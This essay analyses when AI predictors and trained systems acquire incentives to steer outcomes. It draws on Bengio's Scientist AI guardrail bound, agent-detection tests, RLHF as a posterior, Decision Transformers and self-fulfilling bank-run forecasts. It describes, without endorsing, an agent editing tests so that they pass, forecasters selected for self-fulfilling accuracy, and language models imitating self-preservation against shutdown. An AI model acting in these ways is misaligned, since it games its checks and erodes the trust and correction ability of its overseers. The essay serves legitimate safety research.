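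Invariance is also hard to test from outside. A tester who suspects a predictor of favouring an outcome has to find a shuffle that moves that outcome, then ask the predictor both versions of the question. Exact symmetries between everyday events are rare. Real teams have different players and records, and if Red's chance is 40% and Blue's is 30%, swapping them doesn't preserve the prior. Shuffles of the underlying randomness always exist, because the model represents future chance as fair coin flips, but the counterpart of "Red wins" might then be a statement about millions of coin flips that nobody could write down.

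The third difficulty is how invariance, the formal property, relates to the informal ban on training signals that depend on the consequences of a predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that a typical violation of the ban, like the bonus for helping Red, also violates invariance. They leave the exact relation open, and two variations on the team example show why it isn't obvious.

In the first, the designer counts errors about Red ten times as heavily as errors about Blue. The penalty is now 3.6 for overrating Red and 0.36 for overrating Blue, so the objective isn't invariant, even though it doesn't reward any consequence. Fornasiere and colleagues found the same fault in a classifier whose designers count errors on one class double. To avoid it, Bengio and colleagues require that shuffles not change how often training uses a question.

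In the second case, the designer gives a bonus for making the match results easier to predict, whichever team benefits. The ban clearly covers this bonus, but swapping the teams doesn't change it, so this shuffle can't reveal it, though another might.

The second variation is more worrying because a version of it could arise by accident. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own side will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warned that a predictor trained to reduce its errors after deployment would gain by influencing people. He added that training must exclude effects the system merely anticipates, as well as those it observes.

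### Changing how outputs affect the world

The mechanism test does not require symmetry between outcomes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If more ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will go left. The cheese is still on the right 90% of the time, but the mouse's choice now has a different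 effect.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change, and this requirement affects which systems pass the test. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would keep operating as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count reinforcement-learning training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

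A posterior on a fixed dataset raises the same issue. If we change the world but not the dataset or the question, the posterior can't respond, but neither can a mouse that doesn't know about the ice. A fair test has to put information about the change into the data or the question.

### An honest forecaster of its own effects

An honest predictor with that information can appear to fail. Suppose a forecaster publishes the 63% chance of rain from the barometer example, and someone asks it how likely the umbrella stall is to sell out if the newspaper prints that forecast. The correct answer is 70% in a town where people read the forecast and 40% where nobody does. Like the mouse, the forecaster responds differently when only the effect of its forecast changes.

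LawZero's definition of "caring" has the same problem. Under this definition, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way, so this forecaster cares about umbrella sales. But a forecaster that gave the same answer in both towns would be wrong about one of them. LawZero needs such forecasts to be correct, because its guardrail works by predicting the harm that releasing an answer would do.

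Kenton and colleagues add a condition that separates the honest forecaster from one that steers. They count a variable as one a system pursues for its own sake only if the system's response disappears once its output no longer affects anything. The table compares the honest answer about sales with the rain forecast of a second system, which the stall's owner trained to sell umbrellas. In the last column, each system's answer goes into a locked drawer, where it can't affect anything.

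| Answer | Town that reads forecasts | Town that ignores them | The two towns, answer locked away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest system: chance of selling out | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 and 0.40 |
| Owner's system: chance of rain | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 and 0.63 |

The owner's system exaggerates the rain only where exaggeration sells umbrellas. When its forecast can't reach anyone, it gains nothing by exaggerating, so its forecasts no longer differ between the towns. This assumes, as Kenton and colleagues do, that a system doesn't switch answers without a reason. The honest answer about sales still differs between the towns even when it is locked away, because the question is about what the newspaper's readers would do. The mechanism test therefore needs both parts. A system steers through its output if the output responds to a change in its effects, and if that response depends on the output having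 effects at all.

The example keeps the two answers separate because, if the newspaper also printed the sales forecast, that forecast could change sales, and the correct forecast would depend on which forecast was printed.

Fornasiere and colleagues want to use such hypothetical questions throughout training. The system would estimate how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, for various values of q, without being rewarded for the effects of its real answers. They admit that making these estimates accurately is an open problem. One objection is that a passive record of events shows which things occur together but often doesn't show which causes which. Bengio and colleagues partly address this through the prior, which starts from causal models and doesn't let causes come after their effects. They also suggest creating small situations where forecasts influence outcomes and adding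 the results to the dataset.

The drawer example leaves a question open, because Kenton and colleagues also analyse a predictor that has a goal. In *actor-critic* methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each possible action and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Training penalizes the critic for the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. Kenton and colleagues classify this critic as an agent whose goal is a small error. By the same standard, the process of training an honest forecaster has accuracy as its goal. Whether that goal creates a reason to steer events depends on whether the forecaster's outputs can change the events used to score it.

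### Paths from the output to the score

The graph test addresses this using a *causal influence diagram*, which has a node for each decision, chance event and score, with arrows for direct causal influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states the basic rule that a system can't gain from controlling a variable if no path of arrows leads from that variable to the system's score. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), states that an incentive to control something should exist only where the system can influence it. Under both conditions, an incentive to control a variable requires a path from the system's output, through the variable, to the score.

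The rain estimator's forecast may affect umbrella sales, but training scores it against old weather records, and the causal diagram has no arrow from sales to those records. In the diagram for the owner's system, a path runs from the forecast through sales to the score. The test is easy to apply once the diagram is drawn, because it requires no probabilities.

This approach works only if the diagram is right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that if a diagram omits a real arrow from a variable to the score, it no longer shows the incentive, even though the incentive still exists. Suppose engineers train several predictors on old records and then keep the one whose published forecasts did best. A diagram of the training loss alone would omit the path through that choice. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection for the same reason.

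Even a diagram with every arrow in place can mislead. *Agent Incentives* proposed a safer recommender system, scored by the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The recommendations still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those later opinions to the score, so by the graph test the system has no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that this result depends on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, it already reflects how people's opinions shift in response to content. If people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and training would produce different recommendations.

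The two tests therefore disagree. No path runs through the particular user's opinions, yet the system's behaviour adapts to how users in general respond to influence. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence and say it casts doubt on the graph method's reliability. They propose trusting a diagram only if the rules that generate its chance events and scores don't depend on one another. They also note that the proposal's designers probably had a different kind of user model in mind, for which the original conclusion would still hold.

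The actor-critic system produces a second disagreement. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out that one can draw it with the critic as the only decision-maker and the actor as part of the environment's mechanics. In that diagram, the critic has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although the system as a whole pursues reward. A diagram with two agents avoids the mistake, as does a coarser one that treats actor and critic as a single agent. This matters for any design built around a disinterested predictor, because a critic that only tries to be accurate becomes part of a reward-seeking system once something acts on the predictions it rates highest.

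### How much of the safety bound rests on invariance

Bengio and colleagues use invariance to argue about training that does not reach the perfect posterior. They fix a harmful event and call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln [p / (1 − p)].) They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss.

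Two quantities enter the bound. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band, the initial dangerous share is at most R, and the final share is at most C times that, so the average over the bands is at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and provides no protection.

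Invariance isn't used in the proof, but it makes a small C plausible by removing any signal that would guide training towards predictors with particular effects. Bengio's talk illustrates why such a signal matters with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good at each turn, and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Programs still learn to win because training rewards winning, so the rarity of an outcome protects against it only if nothing in training favours it.

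An appendix to the paper breaks the dangerous share of a band into four terms:

dangerous share ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns of error become rare as d grows. N is the number of such patterns, and K₀ allows for a starting distribution that already favours them. K measures how much the features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to reveal about which predictors are dangerous. With a million questions and Ψ = 0.001, dΨ is 1,000, so the bound is useful only if the other three terms together stay well below 1,000. Invariance reduces only K, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't make K zero.

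The argument depends more on the other premises, especially the claim that R is small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, which tends to treat similar conversations alike. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. They also concede in the appendix that Ψ may be much smaller if the training loss barely penalizes the harmful errors.

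A common objection is that any sufficiently capable system with a lasting goal, even accuracy, will seek influence as a means to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that influence can't improve a score computed from a fixed dataset. That is a good answer about the objective, but a network could also acquire an internal goal that the objective never rewarded. Here they rely on the bound, arguing that such a network must either stay close to the posterior or make a rare, coordinated set of errors. This argument is only as strong as the estimates of R and C. As a check, they propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, which could refute a claim that R is small but not confirm it.

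Readers who doubt the estimates can use a simpler result about the limit of training. As the predictor approaches the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not depend on R or C, but it does not cover a predictor that is still far from its target.

Neither result establishes whether the posterior itself is safe to deploy. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small risks from many acceptable answers can add up. If each released answer raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects added, 1,000 answers would raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the honest posterior stays within the limit over a whole deployment. They also measure harm by the posterior's own estimates, so neither the guardrail nor the theorem covers a danger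 for which the dataset contains no evidence.

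## Where the evidence lies decides the matter

The invariance proof in the previous section covers a posterior whose dataset was already fixed. The essay chatbot also matches a posterior, but its target moves from flattery to candour when students' tastes change. The important difference is whether the system's output can affect the event that serves as evidence. Both targets are a prior times a likelihood, but almost any behaviour has that form, so it doesn't distinguish them. Uniqueness doesn't either, since a target that steers events can also be unique.

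### Almost any policy is a posterior

KL-regularized training starts from a reward and ends at the policy π* = π0 exp(r/β) / Z. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln [π*(x) / π0(x)] + β ln Z

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) credits this inverse to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who used it in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The last term is the same for every output, so dropping it doesn't change the posterior.

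We can therefore choose the policy and then work out the reward. Suppose one designer wants the essay chatbot to be candid 98% of the time, and another wants it to flatter 98% of the time.

| | Candid | Mixed | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First designer's target | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward that produces it (β = 1) | 0.67 | −3.40 | −3.00 |
| Second designer's target | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
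| Reward that produces it (β = 1) | −3.91 | −3.40 | 1.59 |

Both targets are exact posteriors under the same prior. We could also construct a posterior target for a chatbot that deceives its users, or for the forecaster that exaggerates the chance of rain to sell umbrellas. We therefore learn almost nothing about what a target favours by showing that it is a posterior.

The target can't include outputs that have zero probability under the prior, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a tighter restriction. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't raise or lower any output's prior probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, which is too small for either target in the table, but at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which allows both. The restriction comes from the scale of the reward, and a designer can loosen it by lowering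 β.

For agents that act over many steps, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that β ln(π*/π0), taken over a whole trajectory, equals the trajectory's reward minus a constant for the starting state, as long as the result of every action is certain. This equality fails when results are random, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the policy alone then doesn't determine the exact reward. In the safe-or-gamble problem, the probabilities of the agent that holds the dynamics fixed are enough to work out that a gamble is worth 0.6 less than the safe act on average, but not that the gamble pays either 4 or nothing.

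But this only limits our ability to recover the original reward. For any policy π, we can still find a reward that fits it by rewarding each action with β ln [π(a | s) / π0(a | s)], whatever happens next. Every state then has a value of zero, so looking ahead changes nothing and the optimal policy is π. Literal conditioning also gives π and doesn't change the probabilities of chance events, so the trajectories of π are an exact posterior even in a random environment.

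A language model at any moment of its training is therefore the posterior for some reward. This doesn't mean that training maximizes a fixed reward, because the implied reward changes whenever the model does, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* warns.

Having a unique target doesn't separate the cases either. LawZero's original proposal relied on each question having exactly one correct probability, but the essay chatbot's target is also unique. At β = 0.5, a perfectly trained chatbot flatters 44% of the time, and no other rate is optimal. Even reward maximization has a unique optimum when one reply scores highest. A unique target leaves the system no discretion, but the objective may have selected that target for its effects.

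### A button with two wirings

A smaller example shows what does separate the cases. A system controls the heater in an office. It either presses a button (a = 1) or leaves it alone (a = 0), and under the prior it does each half the time. Pressing the button turns the heater on, so the state of the heater is s = a. Later the person in the office reports whether they are comfortable. They say yes with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. Let O be the event that they say yes. Conditioning the button on O gives

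P(a = 1 | O) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Suppose an electrician reverses the wiring, so that pressing the button turns the heater off and s = 1 − a. The two likelihoods swap, and the probability of pressing falls to 0.25, although the prior, the person and the condition have not changed. If the electrician disconnects the button instead, the probability is 0.5. The system favours pressing only when pressing leads to comfort.

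We can compare this with other evidence. The prior might include a habit, such as pressing on 80% of cold mornings and 20% of mild ones, where cold and mild mornings are equally common.

| Evidence | Normal wiring | Reversed | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person later reports comfort | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A past meter reading unrelated to the button | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A cold morning, given the habit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
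| A coin lands heads tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cold morning changes the probability of pressing by the same amount under every wiring. This change is larger than the one from the comfort report in the third column, and slightly larger in the first. The cold morning is evidence about what the system tends to do, but pressing the button can't make the morning cold. In intervention notation, P(cold | a = 1) is 0.8, but P(cold | do(a = 1)) is only 0.5. For comfort, both probabilities are 0.9 under normal wiring, because the association comes entirely from the button's effect.

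By Bayes' rule, the posterior for an action depends on its prior probability and on the probability of the evidence given that action. If the action can't affect the evidence, changing what the action does changes neither probability, so the posterior stays the same. This assumes that the prior policy doesn't depend on what the action does, which is false for models of human behaviour. If the action can affect the evidence, changing its effects can change the probability of the evidence, and therefore the posterior.

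Evidence from the past can make the steering more accurate. Suppose the system doesn't know how the electrician wired the button, and gives the normal wiring a probability of w. Then

P(a = 1 | O) = 0.25 + 0.5w

At w = 0.5 the system presses half the time. If it reads the electrician's notes and w rises to 0.9, it presses 70% of the time. Without the condition on comfort, it would still press half the time after reading the notes. Better knowledge of the world changes what this system does only because its designer also told it to assume success.

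### Where the invariance proof stops

The invariance proof assumes that the dataset belongs to the past and that relabelling the future preserves the prior. To see which assumption fails here, let chance be a number u drawn from 1 to 10. Under normal wiring, the person is comfortable if the heater is on and u is at most 9, or if the heater is off and u is at most 3. The two heater settings and ten values of u give 20 equally likely worlds.

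One shuffle reverses the button press and keeps the draw, and the heater and the person's comfort follow from those two. It preserves the prior because it swaps equally likely worlds, and it changes nothing in the past, so it is a consequence shuffle.

The second line of the proof requires σD = D, meaning that the shuffle leaves the evidence unchanged. This holds when the evidence is the meter reading, but not when it is the person's comfort. In nine of the twenty worlds, the button is pressed and the person is comfortable. The shuffle turns these into nine worlds with the button unpressed, and in six of them the person is uncomfortable, so the second line fails. The conclusion fails too. The shuffle exchanges "pressed" with "not pressed", so an invariant target would give each a probability of 0.5, but the conditioned target gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

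The coin shows that this symmetry test is stricter than the test of changing the wiring. Conditioning on heads tomorrow doesn't make the system favour either action, but the target still fails the symmetry test. Swapping heads and tails preserves the prior but changes the target, which gives heads a probability of 1 and tails 0. A target can therefore fail the test because it is conditioned on a future event that the system can't affect. Steering also requires that the output can influence the evidence.

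### The same predictor with and without a fixed condition

A predictor can answer questions about success and still be disinterested. According to Bengio and colleagues, invariance also covers questions that take a future event as given. A full predictor of the office could answer "Did the system press the button, given that the person was comfortable?" with 0.75. If the person was uncomfortable, it could answer 0.125, because worlds where the system pressed the button account for only 0.05 of the 0.40 probability of discomfort.

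The full predictor passes the test that the conditioned system failed. When the future event is part of the question, the shuffle relabels it along with the answer. "The person was comfortable" becomes "the person would have been comfortable after the opposite choice, with the same luck". Twelve of the twenty worlds fit that description, and the system didn't press the button in nine of them. The probability of "not pressed" is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, which matches the original answer, as invariance requires. In the conditioned system, the assumption of comfort isn't part of the question, so the shuffle relabels only the answer.

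Suppose someone connects the predictor to the button. A short program repeatedly queries the predictor with the same question, samples an action from the answer and carries out that action.

| Condition in the question | Probability of pressing | Probability of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The person is comfortable | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The person is uncomfortable | 0.125 | 0.375 |

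The predictor has the same dataset and gives the same answers to every question in every row, yet one program makes the office more comfortable and another makes it less so. The preference enters when someone chooses the condition and acts on the samples, so a person who wanted an uncomfortable office could use this predictor just as well as a person who wanted a comfortable one.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between predicting consequences and selecting for them, and they put any goals in the surrounding program, where people can inspect them. To keep prediction and selection separate in training, they describe a loss with two parts. The first fits explanations to past data, and the second uses those explanations to predict the future. Errors in the second part can't alter the explanations. They haven't shown that this satisfies the formal definition of invariance.

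The distinction matters even though a predictor with a fixed condition is still just predicting, because the office gets warmer as a result of the whole system. It also has practical consequences. When the condition is an input, an auditor can read it and a designer can replace it. Fine-tuning a network directly towards the conditioned target puts the condition into the weights, where nobody can remove it by changing the input.

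### Asking for a high score

The Decision Transformer, which predicts an agent's action from the situation and the total reward that followed, lets us observe both uses in a real model. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model would do with unlimited data:

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × P(G | s, a) / P(G | s)

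π0 is the behaviour that produced the data, and G is the event that the rest of the run earns the requested reward. Conditioning π0 on G is an application of Bayes' rule, with a future reward as the evidence. All the training data come from the past, and the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the recorded actions. But when the model controls an agent, G hasn't happened yet, and the agent's actions help determine whether it will.

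The requested reward is an ordinary input to the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, give the example of entering 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) accordingly describes the ideal model as a family of policies, one for each requested reward. The whole family corresponds to the full predictor, and entering a number fixes the condition. When Chen and colleagues varied the requested score, the achieved score was highly correlated with it on every task they tried, and matched it almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and two simulated locomotion tasks.

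The Key-to-Door experiment shows how large an effect the condition can have. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from agents that acted at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time.

| Trained on 10,000 random runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions, for comparison | 3.1% |
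| Imitation without any reward information | 1.6% |
| Imitation of the successful runs only | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 94.6% |

None of the agents in the data was trying to reach the door. The goal came from the request for success, and imitation without that request didn't reproduce it. Filtering the runs did about as well as the Decision Transformer, which makes sense because both methods condition random behaviour on success.

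Chen and colleagues also built a version that predicts the reward instead of receiving it as an input. This version revised its estimate of the chance of success as a run went on. It learned the same connection between the key and the door from the same kind of data, but predicting success doesn't by itself bring it about.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a simpler method without a transformer matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of locomotion tasks, with far fewer parameters. This suggests that performance depends mostly on conditioning on reward and less on the choice of network. *Decision Titan* (2026) builds on the Decision Transformer and aims to give it a longer memory, since the original can only use a limited stretch of the past.

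Conditioned models are often poor planners. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average reward falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that an action has an unusual result, and α is the share of past runs that earned the requested reward. Each step can earn at most 1. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If ε is zero and the request equals the best achievable reward, the model is optimal as long as some past runs earned that much. But such runs may be extremely rare. In one of their examples, the amount of data needed grows tenfold for every two extra steps.

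They also give a case in which no requested reward works well. Suppose past agents chose a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and the good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. Asking for a reward of 1 makes the model choose the good action half the time. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always choosing the good action would give 90%. The model is a weak optimizer here, but it still favours an action for its effects. If the two actions swapped payoffs, the model would learn to choose the other action more often than past agents did.

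### What the reward measures

The same distinction applies to reward-based training in general and depends on what the reward measures. A GFlowNet's reward can measure fit to old data or success at a task, and this choice determines whether the sampler responds to consequences. We can sort rewards in a similar way for systems that produce text or take actions.

| The reward measures | Example | Would the target change if outputs had different effects? |
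|---|---|---|
| A property of the text alone | The reply contains no curse words | No |
| An evaluator's reaction | The student is satisfied | Yes, if people reacted differently |
| A later state of the world | The server is still running a week after the agent's repair | Yes, if the repair worked differently |

A text property is fixed once the text exists. Conditioning on it selects some texts over others, but the selection would be the same if nobody ever read them. A computer-checkable proof belongs in this row because it is valid or invalid regardless of who sees it.

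Training an agent on task success generally belongs in the last row, because the reward depends on how the world changes after the agent acts.

Some rewards belong in different rows depending on what the system can access. Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. If the tests run on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, passing them is a property of the program. If the agent can edit the tests, "the tests pass" is a state of the world that the agent can bring about without writing a correct program. The reward formula is the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs to know what the agent can access.

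RLHF is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues group it with evaluators' reactions because it rewards outputs for their effects on what evaluators prefer, a description that fits the training of the reward model. Korbak and colleagues treat the reward as a function of the text alone, which fits the later fine-tuning stage, when no human needs to read anything.

### Ratings from the past

One could object that RLHF should have the same protection as the rain estimator, since its evidence also lies in the past. The annotators gave their ratings before fine-tuning began, and the new chatbot can't change them.

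The ratings are past evidence about what people like. They play the same role as the electrician's notes, which showed how the button works but gave no reason to press it. A system that only conditioned on the ratings would better estimate how likely a student is to enjoy a given reply. RLHF also conditions the new reply on receiving a high score. Nobody has yet approved that reply, so the approval is an assumption, like the assumption that the person in the office will be comfortable.

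The objection is right that once developers freeze the reward model, the chatbot's target no longer depends on how today's users react. If students came to dislike flattery, the frozen reward model would still give it a high score and the target would still favour it. But as with the installed thermostat, the dependence on consequences lies in the process that made the chatbot. If the annotators had preferred candour, training would have produced a candid chatbot.

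That dependence is on particular people, the annotators. Korbak and colleagues point out that annotators may not represent the general population, and that they agreed with one another only 68% of the time in one well-known project and 72% in another. Conditioning on approval therefore means choosing whose approval counts. The condition does become a property of the text when a chatbot exploits an error in the reward model, because the chatbot can then score well with text that none of the annotators would have liked.

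The protection weakens further if developers collect new ratings of the chatbot's own replies and train again, because the replies from one round then affect the evidence for the next. LawZero's design also allows the observed effects of a predictor's answers into the dataset for a later training run, but training uses them differently. LawZero would record "this annotator approved this reply" as a fact for the next predictor to explain, while RLHF would use that approval to make similar replies more common.

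### Side effects of a text-only reward

Any text that people read can affect them, even if the filter that selected it looks only at the words. One might conclude that no reward for a deployed system is free of consequences.

Consequence-independence concerns why the target favours an output. The output may still have effects, and we can change them to check whether they are the reason. Suppose a company's filter rejects any chatbot reply to a student that mentions a fault. The candid and mixed replies are both rejected, so the chatbot always flatters.

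| Condition | Flattery if most students enjoy it | Flattery if most students dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| The student is satisfied | 42% | 6% |
| The reply mentions no faults | 100% | 100% |

The filter doesn't depend on how students react, and it produces far more flattery than conditioning on their satisfaction does. A target can be consequence-independent and still be harmful, because consequence-independence doesn't require the chosen text to be good for anyone. A filter that accepts only working malware would be another example.

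The check also has to cover why the company chose the filter. If the company tried ten filters and kept the one that sold the most subscriptions, it selected that filter for its effects, just as the engineers do when they keep the predictor whose published forecasts did best.

### Predicting people who have goals

The last objection is to the assumption that the prior policy doesn't respond to the wiring. Suppose the office keeps records from past occupants, who liked warmth. They pressed the button 90% of the time when it turned the heater on, and 10% of the time when an electrician had reversed the wiring. A predictor trained on these records can accurately forecast what an occupant would do under either wiring. If someone connects the forecast to the button, the heater will be on 90% of the time whichever way it is wired.

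This predictor is conditioned only on past evidence, not on comfort. It still steers the temperature, because the people in the records had a goal and the program carries out what they would have done. If no one acts on the forecast, it is only a correct statement about the occupants. Conditioning only on past evidence therefore guarantees less when the outputs imitate people. The posterior adds no preferences, but acting on its samples can reproduce preferences already in the data.

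Language models learn from text by people who were often trying to persuade others, sell something or protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that models trained to predict the next word may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A designer could use no rewards based on consequences and still get a chatbot that argues against being shut down, because a person in its position would.

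To fix this, they change what the predictor learns to predict. Before training, they separate facts from claims in a process they call *contextualization*. A measurement goes into the dataset as a fact, while an ordinary sentence becomes a record that someone said it. For example, the dataset would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor must then estimate separately whether the claim is true. A question about the shape of the Earth should produce a probability rather than an imitation of what some author would write. For the same reason, their design doesn't start from an existing language model.

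Whether this works is an open question. Most text outside science and mathematics consists of claims, so the predictor would get little direct practice at stating facts in those areas. Bengio and colleagues expect it to generalize because facts explain many claims at once, but they say this premise needs testing.

With contextualization, the predictor can also still imitate. Bengio and colleagues note that asking how likely each possible word is to come next in a text recovers ordinary next-word prediction. They present this as evidence that the design keeps all of a language model's abilities. A user could use the same method to ask what a persuasive writer would say next, one word at a time, and publish the result.

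## Predictions that change what they predict

A system that earns no reward and does not assume success can still have an incentive to favor one outcome. Suppose its only task is to give accurate probabilities, but people read them and react. A warning that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their savings. If someone then selects forecasters for accuracy, they may choose the one whose warning caused the bank to fail.

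### Two forecasts that come true

A newspaper plans to publish the chance that next week a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If the published figure is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.2. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, enough depositors panic to raise the chance to 0.95. If the newspaper publishes nothing, the chance is 0.6, because depositors are already nervous.

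A forecast q of an event y is *consistent* if it is still correct after its release:

q = P(y | do(release q))

Only two figures are consistent. Publishing 0.2 makes the chance 0.2, and publishing 0.95 makes it 0.95. Researchers call these figures *performative fixed points*. By contrast, publishing 0.4 makes the chance 0.2, and publishing 0.6 makes it 0.95, although 0.6 would have been correct if nobody had read it.

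According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it. Their proofs use a theorem that guarantees at least one consistent forecast if the true chance changes smoothly with the published forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) gives a smooth bank-run example with three consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover our bank, because its depositors change their behaviour abruptly at 0.5, but the bank still has two consistent forecasts.

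### Accuracy that rewards the run

A common measure of accuracy is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected log loss of each consistent forecast is

- at 0.2: −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.50 nats
- at 0.95: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20 nats

Suppose two forecasters each cover 100 banks like this one. The first publishes a 0.2 probability of a run every time and sees about 20 runs, and the second publishes 0.95 and sees about 95. Both are honest and perfectly calibrated, but an editor who keeps the forecaster with the lower loss will keep the second, whose forecasts made runs nearly certain and therefore easier to predict.

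The forecasts affect the editor's evidence of skill, just as the button affected the office worker's comfort. Old records would avoid this problem, because a new forecast can't change them. So a forecast that changes the event it predicts affects the evidence only when someone uses that event to train or select the forecaster.

Selecting on realized accuracy can also favour false forecasts. Suppose the depositors of another bank react more mildly. Each point added to the forecast raises the true chance of a run by a quarter of a point, and the only consistent forecast is 0.3. Let the penalty be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise.

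| Published forecast | True chance after release | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.210 |
| 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.210 |

A forecast of 0.20 gets the best score, even though it is 7.5 percentage points too low. Understating the danger calms depositors slightly, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score more than the error hurts it.

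A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule can fail when forecasts do affect events, even if there is only one consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent unless it rules out some outcome. In their simulations of 948 random problems with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

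### Changing the score

One could try to repair the scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the error as small as we like if we know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But the stakes then have to vary enormously. They describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, the repaired rule still rewards either the highest or the lowest consistent forecast most, so the bank forecaster could be accurate and still have a reason to cause a run.

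A different repair is to stop rewarding forecasters for easy events. If p is the true chance after release, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring only the first term. Under this rule, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.95 both get a perfect score of zero at the first bank, and understating the danger at the second bank no longer improves the score.

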